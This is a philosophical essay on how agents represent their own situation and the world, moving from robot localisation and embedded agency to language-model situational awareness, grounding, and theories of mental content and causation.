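The kidnapped robot problem tests the opposite case, where the sensors work but the record of movement is wrong. Someone picks up the robot and puts it down somewhere else without its wheels turning. Suppose the robot in the table is moved this way from cell 3 to cell 1, then drives around the ring and gets a correct reading in each cell. After the second reading, it again assigns a probability of 0.25 to every cell. After the fourth, it assigns 0.64 to cell 4, where it now is. Kidnapping is an intervention on the robot's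 location, and the recovery shows that the robot's belief tracks that location through the sensor.

The basic method assumes that only the robot's location systematically affects its sensor readings. Museum visitors violated this assumption by standing around the robots and blocking their sensors. Fox and colleagues therefore had the robots use only readings that probably came from objects on the map, such as walls. With this filter, the robots could track their position in dense crowds.

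The belief is about the robot that holds it because, as with the battery register, the robot is wired to take readings from its own sensor and wheels. Nothing in the calculation identifies which robot the belief is about.

### A model inside the world it models

The robot in the ring has a map of the corridor but not of its own memory, even though its memory is also in the corridor. Its designers can leave the memory out because it doesn't affect where the doors are. An agent that tried to model everything would have to model itself too.

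*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and made of the same kind of material. The paper calls agents like Emmy embedded.

An embedded agent cannot contain a complete, up-to-date copy of its world. In a finite world, this follows from counting states. Suppose a robot's memory has three bits and the only thing outside it is a light switch. The memory has eight possible states, but the memory and the switch together have sixteen. At least two states of the world must therefore correspond to the same memory state, so the memory cannot distinguish every state of the world. Adding memory does not help, because it also adds states to the world.

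This does not rule out a complete theory of the world, since a world with simple laws could have a short description. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also runs the agent, and measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program may take a very long time to run, so an agent that knew it might still be unable to work out what was behind the next door.

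A second difficulty arises when the model affects what it represents. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders look at each map and build the road somewhere else. No map would be accurate, however large or detailed.

Complete self-knowledge could also interfere with choosing. To compare two routes, a robot might estimate its chance of arriving early if it takes each one. But if it already knows that it will take the long route, it assigns a probability of zero to taking the short one. The usual formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero, so the robot gets no estimate for the short route.

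The best-known mathematical ideal of a learning agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, avoids these problems by standing outside its world, like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist because AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, because no computer can run AIXI exactly, the first AIXI would not consider an environment containing a second. Guarantees that assume the true environment is among those considered would then not apply.

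An embedded agent with a good theory of the world still has to locate itself in that world. One proposal that Demski and Garrabrant discuss has three parts: what the agent can learn about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects them. Like the red dot, the bridging hypothesis locates the agent in the world it represents. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure that this is the right structure, and say they don't imagine babies learning this way. A bridging hypothesis may not always be necessary, since the robot in the ring has sensors and wheels that connect its belief to its own body without one.

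### What language models represent about their situation

Language models learn mostly from text, much of which describes the world from no particular position, like Perry's guidebook. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes general information, such as how companies train language models, from self-locating information, such as the fact that this model is itself a language model and a particular company is training it now. A model could have a lot of general information but little self-locating information.

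*Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) defines situational awareness as a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and introduces a large early test of it, the Situational Awareness Dataset. The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Among other things, they test whether a model can recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, tell an internal evaluation from real use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is.

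All 16 models in the study did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are less relevant now than a comparison within the study. Chat models, which developers train further to act as assistants, did better on the dataset than the base models they came from, but not on tests of general knowledge. This fits Carlsmith's distinction, because the extra training seems to have improved the models' information about themselves without improving their general information.

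The result does not show how the models reached their answers. The extra training may have helped them use clues about their situation, or it may have taught them what an assistant is supposed to say about itself. A memorised sentence is a less plausible explanation when a model recognises its own text than when it answers "I am a language model". In *AI Awareness*, a review of this research, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that test results can depend on how a question is worded and that test questions may have leaked into training data. They also cite researchers who think apparent self-awareness in language models could be sophisticated pattern recognition.

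If a developer trains a model to state the belief "I am deployed", meaning that it is in public use, and then releases it, the statement is true but does not track the deployment. The developer's plan caused both the statement and the release. If the developer had cancelled the release, the model would still have made the same statement in the laboratory.

If 99 of every 100 conversations were with the public and the rest were tests, a model that always answered "I am deployed" would be right 99 percent of the time, but its answer would carry no information about which kind of conversation it was in. If it were scored on equal numbers of each kind, it would be right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

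The date raises the same problem. A model's training data ends, but people may use the model for years afterwards. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes from a twenty-year sleep in the same belief states as before. Many of his beliefs, such as that he is a young man, have become false. A model that treats the last year in its training data as the present makes a similar mistake. If the developer includes the current date in the model's instructions, the model's answers can depend on it.

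A model that represents a conversation as a test is also locating itself. Like the campers, two models could have the same general information about how companies test models and still differ on whether this conversation is a test. Whether it is a test can affect a model's answer only through the model's input, such as the wording of a request or the results of a web search. If a test and a real conversation gave the model exactly the same input, it couldn't tell them apart, however much general knowledge it had.

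Tracking here therefore depends on two links. The clues must depend on whether the conversation is a test, and the model's internal state must depend on the clues. Suppose testers tend to use invented company names, and a model represents a conversation as a test whenever one appears. Researchers can check the second link by changing only the name. The first link depends on the testers, so if they start using real companies' names, the model's state will stop tracking whether it is in a test, even though the model hasn't changed.

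Self-location matters more when a model can act on the computer it runs on. Suppose twelve copies of the same agent are running on one machine, and an operator tells one of them to shut itself down. The operating system lists all twelve, each with its own number. The agent can identify itself correctly by requesting its own number, because the system returns the number of whichever program made the request. If it instead searched the list for "the language model agent", it would find twelve matches and might shut down one of the others.

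## Why representing an outside fact is thought to need a causal link to it

A language model can tell a test from ordinary use only if something in its input depends on the difference. Many philosophers defend the stronger claim that an agent cannot represent an outside thing without some causal connection to it. People often confuse two arguments for a causal link. The argument from reference concerns what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. The argument from success concerns whether an agent that acts on the state will do the right thing.

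### The argument from reference

The ring-shaped corridor has four cells, with doors at cells 1 and 2. Suppose the robot's map of it consists of four records, A to D, and stores only which records are neighbours and which are marked as having doors. Of the 24 ways to pair the records with the cells, two match the corridor perfectly: the one the designers intended (A with 1, B with 2, C with 3, D with 4) and its mirror image (A with 2, B with 1, C with 4, D with 3). The map's structure therefore doesn't determine whether record A stands for cell 1 or cell 2. If the floor above has an identical corridor, the structure doesn't determine which floor the map represents either.

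The problem gets worse if any relation can count as being neighbours. We can list four coffee mugs in any order, count two mugs as neighbours if they are next to each other in the list or at opposite ends of it, and say that the first two "have doors". The map then fits the mugs as well as it fits the corridor.

So something besides structure has to make this a map of the corridor, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that causation is part of the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls his principle a causal constraint on reference, meaning that a word can refer to a thing only if it has the right kind of causal connection to it. If an ant crawling over sand happened to trace a line that looked like Winston Churchill, few people would say that the ant had represented him, however good the likeness.

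The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar point that Dennis Stampe made in 1977 about a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. Similarly, record A may stand for cell 1 because the robot's door sensor and wheels usually lead the robot to select record A when it is in cell 1.

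The weakest step is the inference that, because structure is not enough, causation is what is missing. An engineer could instead decide that record A stands for cell 1, much as people agreed that "%" means percent. But the record would then get its meaning from the engineer's thoughts, which must already be about the cell. Philosophers call this derived meaning, and the argument from reference concerns states whose meaning is not derived.

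A sceptic might add that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted, just as "neighbour" can. The usual reply is that causation itself connects the record to the cell, whatever anyone means by the word. This reply works only if causation is a real feature of the world. Putnam (1984) points out that empiricists who think people read causation into events cannot use it to explain how signs connect with objects, and that statistical association is too weak to explain the connection either.

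### The argument from success

In the warehouse where pallets block the main corridor half the time, suppose a trip succeeds if the robot takes the long way when the corridor is blocked and the main corridor when it is clear. Let q be the probability that the robot takes the long way. If its choice is independent of the corridor, its chance of success is

0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is. No fixed choice beats 50 percent, and neither does tossing a coin. A robot that follows a flag that is right 90 percent of the time succeeds on 90 percent of its trips.

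Information theory generalises this. Let F be the fact, R the robot's internal state and A its action. If R is the only route by which the fact can affect the action, then

I(F;A) ≤ I(F;R)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Whatever an observer could learn about the corridor from the robot's route, they could learn at least as well by reading the flag, because the planner can lose information about the corridor but has nowhere else to get it. The flag carries 0.53 bits. If the planner misread it one time in ten, the robot would choose correctly 82 percent of the time, and its route would carry about 0.32 bits. If the flag were stuck, both quantities would be zero.

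The condition that R is the only causal path matters because a foreman could radio the robot about the corridor, and the robot's route would then depend on the corridor even while the flag was stuck.

The argument is also about adapting to a fact, which differs from succeeding. The difference is clear in the tidier warehouse, where pallets block the corridor only one percent of the time.

| Robot's rule | Success when pallets block the corridor half the time | Success when they block it 1 percent of the time |
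|---|---|---|
| Always take the main corridor | 50% | 99% |
| Always take the long way | 50% | 1% |
| Follow the flag | 90% | 90% |

In the tidy warehouse, the robot makes fewer mistakes if it ignores the flag. Only one raised flag in twelve is correct there, so the flag is worth obeying only if hitting a pallet is more than eleven times as bad as a needless detour. An agent can therefore succeed nearly always without tracking a fact, and a state can track a fact too poorly to be worth acting on.

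### Correlation without a direct link

The success argument requires the state to correlate with the fact, but the fact does not have to cause the state. Suppose staff follow a delivery timetable when they unload pallets into the corridor, and a program raises the flag according to the same timetable. The timetable causes both events, and the pallets have no effect on the flag. If the flag is right 90 percent of the time, the robot does as well as it did with a camera. The difference appears when someone intervenes, for example by clearing the pallets early. The flag set by the timetable would stay up, while one set by a camera would drop.

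The philosopher Fred Dretske based his theory of content on indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, for Dretske, a state indicates a condition if, given certain background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A common cause of the state and the condition can make this certain, but coincidence cannot. In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate that someone is there.

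Designers can also supply the correlation. Suppose a robot leaves the factory with the width of its customer's corridor in memory and never measures it. Because the width does not change, only a comparison across warehouses can show whether the stored number depends on it. If the designers measured every corridor, robots with wider corridors have larger numbers. If they copied one number into every robot, it is right in some warehouses by luck. Natural selection can supply the correlation in animals, which may inherit a response to a predator they have never met.

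Beliefs about the future depend on indirect causal links, such as a shared cause. A blockage at three o'clock cannot cause a belief that the robot forms at noon, but the timetable can cause both. Beliefs about the present state of a distant star work the same way. The light an astronomer sees tonight left the star long ago, and the star's earlier state caused both that light and the star's present state. A belief can refer to a future blockage by combining parts, such as "corridor" and "blocked", that already have causal connections to things in the world.

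Numbers are a harder case because the addition function is an abstract object, and it is difficult to see how it could cause anything. Nobody can change the sum of 7 and 5 to see whether a calculator's display changes too. The success argument still works here. The keys that someone presses cause the display to change, and they also mathematically determine the right answer. The display therefore correlates with the right answer across problems, although no number affects the calculator.

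The argument from reference cannot be defended in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists typically respond that a causal connection is enough to give a state content but is not necessary, and that symbols for numbers and logical relations get their content in some other way, perhaps from their role in reasoning. They may have to say the same about a thought that is about itself, since nothing causes itself. Unicorns and other nonexistent things cannot cause anything either, though a thought of a unicorn may be built from thoughts of horses and horns. If these exceptions are granted, not every representation needs a causal link to what it represents. The requirement remains plausible for the simplest representations of physical things, from which an agent could build others.

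### Which causes count

The term "causal link" needs a more exact meaning. On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so an obstruction flag that a thumbprint can also raise means "obstruction or thumbprint" and is never wrong. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or". The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If Mick's talk about a childhood dog reminds Scott of a childhood cat, the crude theory implies that Scott's thought means "cat or talk of dogs".

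Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. For the robot, these might include a clean lens and good light, which would rule out thumbprints. But even in normal conditions, a pallet raises the flag by reflecting light that produces a pattern of pixels in the camera, so the proposal does not explain why the flag represents the pallet rather than the pixels. Fodor also asked why a state that means one thing in good light should not mean something else in bad light.

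On Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, a state represents obstructions if obstructions cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because obstructions do. Suppose an engineer alters the camera program so that it no longer responds to dark shapes in the corridor. Pallets will stop raising the flag, and so will thumbprints, which raised it only by looking like such shapes. If the engineer instead teaches the program to recognise thumbprints and ignore them, pallets will still raise the flag. The thumbprints' effect depends on the pallets' effect, but not the other way round, so a flag raised by a thumbprint is an error.

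Fodor's test handles thumbprints but not every case. A power surge could set the memory cell to 1 independently of pallets. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa similarly point out that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state. Pixels are also a problem again. If the program stops responding to a certain pixel pattern, pallets that produce this pattern no longer affect the flag. But if someone repaints the pallets and they produce a different pattern, the old pattern still raises the flag. The pallets' effect depends on the pixels' effect and not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the flag represents pixels.

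Another question is why one cause should depend on another in this way. In the robot, the thumbprints' effect on the flag depends on the pallets' effect because the designers wrote the program to detect obstructions. But this explains the dependence by what the flag is for, and several philosophers have built a separate theory on that idea.

### What the state is for

The height of the mercury in a glass thermometer can depend on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same tube might serve as a pressure gauge. The height represents temperature because the thermometer's function is to measure temperature. Teleological theories of content apply this idea to states that nobody designed. On the most common account, a biological trait's function is the past effect that led natural selection to favour it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because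 only pumping helped ancestral animals survive. Learning and training can give states functions in a similar way.

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state acquires this function when evolution or learning recruits it because it indicates something. After that, it can fail to perform the function, so it can misrepresent. But indication in Dretske's sense requires certainty, so a flag that was right only 90 percent of the time during testing never indicated an obstruction.

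Dretske worried more about certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked properly and misrepresented nothing. Dretske's first answer was that a creature represents the thing it detects only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. A robot that learned to detect pallets by their echoes as well as their appearance would represent pallets, because no fixed list of sensor patterns would cover everything that might raise its flag. But this would rule out the contents of innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

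Ruth Millikan starts instead from the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. On her theory, a state represents the condition that had to hold in the past for the consumer, when it used the state, to do what selection favoured it for doing. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, but this fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the frog's visual state represents food. In the robot, the planner is the consumer. Its detours saved time only when something blocked the corridor, so the flag represents an obstruction and is false when a thumbprint triggers it. Unlike Dretske's theory, Millikan's does not require the state ever to have been fully reliable. Beavers slap their tails on the water to warn others of danger, and a slap can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms.

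Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with the example of an invented species of colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at something red, and selection favours the mutation only because this keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents a place free of predators, even though these kimu would run towards a red flag in the middle of a pack of predators. Millikan accepts this result. Critics would rather say that the state represents red, because it responds to red things.

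The dispute may ultimately be about what people want content to explain. An engineer has to know which shapes the camera program responds to in order to predict when the warehouse flag will go up, and what the detour was for in order to say when the flag is wrong. Theories based on what a state responds to are better suited to explaining how perception works, while Millikan's theory is better suited to judging error.

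### Structural resemblance

Neither kind of theory explains well why a map is so useful. A flag carries one fact at a time, but a map of a hundred shelves implies thousands of distances, most of which no sensor has ever measured. Other philosophers therefore say that a representation gets its content from its structural resemblance to what it represents. The relations among the parts of the map match those among the parts of the warehouse. On this view, a representation is wrong where the relations don't match, so it can be partly wrong, like the map of Toronto that was right only about the highways.

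Resemblance alone cannot determine what a representation is about, for the reasons that led Putnam and Stampe to appeal to causation. Resemblance runs both ways, so if it were enough, a corridor would represent its map. A map of a ring-shaped corridor also matches the corridor upstairs, or even four coffee mugs if any relation among them counts. Limiting the theory to natural relations, such as distances in metres, rules out the mugs, and a more detailed map will fit fewer places. But no amount of detail would rule out an exact duplicate of the building somewhere else.

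The two ideas work better together. In Robert Cummins's account, functions determine which thing a representation is aimed at, and some versions of the theory count only the resemblances that a system evolved to exploit. The robot's map could then represent this warehouse because the planner uses it to steer here, and represent shelf 62 as being next to the dock because of how the map is arranged. The argument from reference supports requiring a causal or historical link for the map to represent this particular warehouse, but not for every detail on the map.

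### Swampman and the accidental network

A well-known thought experiment challenges theories that derive content from history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would seem to discuss philosophy just as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning produced Swampman, so on teleological theories his brain states have no functions and represent nothing.

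Many people find this hard to believe. Dretske replies by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge does not move with the level of petrol in the tank. Dretske argues that the gauge is not broken, though it may look broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Others reply that a theory of content describes the real nature of representation, as chemistry describes the real nature of water, and that intuitions about imaginary cases are no better a guide to the nature of representation than to the nature of water.

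Consciousness makes these replies less convincing. If Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's, he plausibly has the same sensations, and it plausibly seems to him that he is looking at something red. But if it seems that way to him, he is already representing something as red. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that Swampman has sensations, as well as representations.

Swampman's states can more easily have content under theories that do not rely on history. The dependence in Fodor's theory holds at a single moment, so Swampman could have it at once. The argument from success supports attributing content to some of his states but not others. When Swampman opens his eyes, his visual states begin to depend on the trees in front of him, and he can walk around them. His memory of the way to Davidson's house will get him there, but only by luck, since it would have been the same if the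 house had been on the other side of town.

The same issue arises for neural networks. Developers usually fill a network with random numbers before training it. By an extraordinary coincidence, these could be exactly the numbers that months of training gave another network. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state needs a suitable history of selection to represent something in the world. On this view, the accidental network's states represent nothing, although it answers every question the same way as the trained one. An ordinary copy of a trained network differs because its numbers come from the training.

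If history matters in this way, experiments on a network's present workings cannot fully establish that it represents something, because they would give the same results for the accidental twin. Researchers would also have to know how the network came to be as it is, which in practice they usually do.

### Systems trained on text

Language models are a better test of these theories than Swampman, because they exist and people disagree about them. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model that learns only how words relate to other words is in the same position as the robot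 with four records and no sensors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that "grounding", the usual term for what such a system lacks, covers five different things. The table applies them to the word "dock".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dock" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual loading docks |
| Sensorimotor | Inner representations of how docks look or how to drive up to one |
| Relational | Other words, such as "lorry" and "unload" |
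| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dock" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about docks |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dock" to the world. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open how either came to be about docks. An inner image of a dock needs an explanation of what it represents just as much as the word does. Giving a language model pictures as well as text therefore doesn't by itself connect its words to the world.

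Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal chain, which may be long and indirect. And evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried this information.

Language models meet the causal condition fairly easily, because people who had seen docks wrote about them, and their text shaped the model. People rely on similar causal chains to learn about quarks or ancient cities, although a model trained on text depends on them completely. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two related arguments about words. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the words a model receives are already connected to things by the history of their use. Koch argues that a name produced by a model can inherit its reference from the training data, much as a student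 can refer to Napoleon after reading about him.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, not for being right about docks. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers that people judge helpful and accurate. If this training favours internal states because they help the model give true answers, then what counts as success depends on how the world is. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

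The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when models are already impressive before that stage. This is not a strong objection, because how well a system performs is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. A frog's visual states can be about flies even though the frog's abilities are limited.

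The problem of whether a state represents pixels or pallets is more serious when a model is trained on people's judgments. People who compare a model's answers reward the ones they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken, training reinforces the mistake. It is therefore unclear whether training selects a state for carrying information about docks or about what people believe about docks, just as it was unclear whether the bacteria's magnets indicate oxygen or magnetic north. Checking answers against the world, for example by running a program the model has written, would help separate the two.

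A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper worried that their two conditions for representation are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller, such as the one that holds an oven at a set temperature, until it behaves as they want. Under the two conditions, the controller may well represent the temperature. This is a problem only if representation requires understanding or a mind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say that it does not.

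Rhee accepts that language models may inherit a kind of reference from people, but thinks the usual image of a word "hooking onto" an object is too simple. People judge what a speaker is referring to by how the speaker uses a word, including whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, take correction, and return to the same topic later. Rhee calls the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses around an expression its referential profile. On this account, such profiles leave traces in text, and training turns those traces into numerical relations inside the model. This gives the model a derivative form of reference without human understanding.

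Referential profiles help explain how a model distinguishes the two cities, but they do not remove the need for a link to the world. Like the map of the ring, a profile made only of relations among words could fit more than one world. Rhee keeps the link by tracing the relations back to people's dealings with the things they wrote about. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

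According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, adding a robot body gives a language model no new power to refer if the model only translates requests into commands for a separate controller. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained together on images, language, movements, and readings from the robot's own body. Training can then favour internal states because they help the robot bring about a result in the world.

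A camera or a body also provides a link to facts that change after training, which text cannot provide. Suppose someone asks a language model whether the main corridor of a particular warehouse is blocked right now. If its input contains no information about the corridor, the model can at best go by how often such corridors are blocked, so its answer will be the same whether or not a pallet is there. The answer can still be about that corridor, and it can be false. If the model received images from a camera in the corridor, its answer would be about the same corridor but could change when a pallet arrived.

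## Whether what a state represents helps cause action

The voltage of the warehouse robot's flag would produce the same detour even if the flag meant something else. Some philosophers therefore worry that content does nothing to bring about action, even though citing the flag's content is the obvious way to explain the detour.

### The argument that content is idle

The argument runs as follows:

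1. The vehicle's physical properties, together with the rest of the machine, are enough to cause the movement.
2. The vehicle's content depends on its relations to things outside the machine, or on its history.
3. A physical duplicate with different relations or a different history would move in the same way.
4. So the content makes no difference to the movement.

An engineer can confirm the first premise by tracing the robot's circuits, since the voltage is the only property of the flag that affects the planner. The second premise follows from most theories of what fixes content. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* gives the standard human example. A person thinks about water because there is water in her world, while a physically identical twin on a planet with a different liquid that seems just like water thinks about that liquid. An exact copy of the robot, in a building where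 its camera watches a lift, would illustrate the third premise. A 1 in the copy's memory would mean that something blocks the lift, but when both robots' flags are at 1, both planners would send the same signals to the wheels.

The worry is that a belief's meaning is irrelevant to what the believer does. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor, 1997) quotes Fred Dretske, who hoped to refute this conclusion, comparing the problem to a brick that breaks a window. The brick may come from Hoboken, New Jersey, but that has nothing to do with why the glass broke. Lalor also mentions a comparison with money. A shop accepts a $20 note because of how it looks, so a good forgery works just as well.

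The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which is related, concerns a conflict between four principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* lists them: mental states have physical effects, every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, mental properties are not identical to physical properties, and an effect does not normally have two separate sufficient causes. If the physical cause of an arm's movement is already sufficient, a distinct mental cause is redundant. According to *Content and causation*, this seems to leave three options: mental states have no physical effects, they are identical to physical states, or each action has two sufficient causes.

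Answering Kim's exclusion argument would not be enough to show that content helps cause action. If every belief were identical to some brain state, beliefs would cause movements. But the same type of brain state could still have a different content in the twin, so it would remain unclear whether the content helped cause the movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* accordingly treats exclusion and the dependence of content on the outside world as separate problems.

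Lalor objects that the idleness argument describes behaviour too narrowly, as bodily movement. In one of his examples, Theo wants briquettes for his grill but cannot recognise them. He finds a dealer in the phone book and buys what the dealer certifies as briquettes. In a community that used the word for a different fuel, the same movements would have brought him that fuel instead. Lalor concludes that the causal powers of Theo's desire depend partly on his surroundings. A defender can reply that Theo's fingers dialled the same number in both cases, and that the dealer's stock made the difference. The example still shows that the argument, even if sound, covers only movements and not what they achieve.

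### Dretske's reply: content explains the wiring

Dretske accepts that the flag's voltage sets off the detour, but he thinks we also need to explain why a 1 leads to a detour and not to something else. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the room cools below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the thermostat, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

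Dretske's claim is that content can be a structuring cause in systems that learn. Suppose the warehouse robot starts without any rule for using its flag. It stores four numbers, written Q, one for each combination of flag value and route. Each number estimates the reward for taking that route when the flag has that value. The reward is 1 if the robot takes the long way when the corridor is blocked or the main corridor when it is clear, and 0 otherwise. After each trip, the robot adjusts the number for the combination it has just tried:

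Q(flag, route) ← Q(flag, route) + 0.1 × (reward − Q(flag, route))

All four numbers start at 0.5. On the first trip, the flag is at 1, the robot happens to try the long way, and a pallet is in the corridor. Q(1, long way) rises to 0.55. The next time the robot takes the long way with the flag at 1, a thumbprint rather than a pallet has raised the flag, so the reward is 0 and the number falls to 0.495. If pallets block the corridor half the time and the flag is right 90 percent of the time, the numbers will eventually hover around those in the first row below. The second row is for a robot whose installer crossed two wires, so its flag is wrong 90 percent of the time.

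| Robot | Flag 1, long way | Flag 1, main corridor | Flag 0, long way | Flag 0, main corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct wires | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Crossed wires | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After training, each robot takes the route with the higher number, so a 1 sends the first robot the long way and the second down the main corridor. Their planners started out the same, and the voltage for a 1 is the same in both. The robots respond differently because, during training, a 1 usually coincided with a blocked corridor for the first robot and a clear corridor for the second.

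Learning also narrows down what a state represents. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, explains this part of Dretske's theory with an internal state that both cows and horses can cause. If the state leads someone to fetch a milking stool, fetching it is useful only when a cow is there. Learning therefore strengthens the link between the state and fetching the stool because of the times a cow was there, and the state comes to represent cows. Similarly, the robot's flag comes to represent obstructions and not thumbprints.

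One of Ludwig's two main objections is that the same belief can lead to many different actions. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may do nothing, return the insult or plot revenge, depending on what else they believe and want. Suppose an engineer later adds a program that calls a forklift whenever the flag is at 1. The flag's content seems to explain the call just as well as the detour, but the robot's training explains only the detour.

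His second objection concerns timing. On Dretske's theory, the flag represents an obstruction only once training has given it control of the robot's route because of what it indicated. By then, a 1 already causes a detour, so the flag's content can't explain how that link formed. What the flag indicated earlier, before it represented anything, explains the link.

Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argue in *The structuring causes of behavior* that treating meanings as structuring causes would force Dretske to distinguish between meanings far more finely than anyone ordinarily does. Even then, they say, facts about the information a state carried would explain the wiring better than facts about its meaning. They conclude that the real structuring causes are facts about which conditions actually occurred together, rather than facts about information or meaning.

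The robot's learning rule shows why. Suppose a second robot's flag switched at random during training and, by luck, matched the first robot's flag on every trip. That flag would carry no information in Dretske's sense, because nothing guaranteed the match. But the learning rule uses only the flag's value, the route and the reward, so if the two robots tried the same routes, they would end up with the same four numbers.

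This is a serious problem for Dretske, because things can occur together without representing each other. A thumbprint and a raised flag can occur together, but neither can be right or wrong about the other. Part of Dretske's reply still holds. The match between the flag and the corridor on past trips helped cause the robot's present habits, so a relation to the outside world can affect how a machine is wired, even though this relation is not the one that gives the flag its content.

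### Changing the content to see whether the action changes

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. We could therefore test whether a state's content causes action by changing the content and seeing whether the action changes. This is hard to do without also changing something else that affects the action.

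| Intervention | Vehicle | Content | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the flag from 1 to 0 | Changes | Changes from "blocked" to "clear" | Changes |
| Substitute the duplicate robot, whose flag is about a lift | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Make 0 the code for "blocked" and rewrite the planner to match | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The first intervention changes the vehicle as well as the content, so it does not settle the question. Yetman similarly argues that researchers may describe interventions on neural networks in abstract terms, but what they change is the physical state of a processor. The second intervention separates content from vehicle, and its result supports the idleness argument.

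The third intervention favours content. Suppose half of a fleet uses 1 for "blocked" and the other half uses 0. Robots across the fleet take a detour when their flag represents the corridor as blocked, but no single voltage goes with a detour. Knowing what a robot's flag represents is therefore more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing the flag's voltage.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this idea. A causal model can describe a system at a high level, with variables such as "the two shapes are the same", and leave out how the hardware implements them. The paper suggests that a physical state can inherit its content from the variable it implements. This works only if other parts of the model, such as its inputs and outputs, already have contents. Otherwise the high-level variable in the robot is just "the state that leads to a detour",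 a description that fits the duplicate with the lift equally well.

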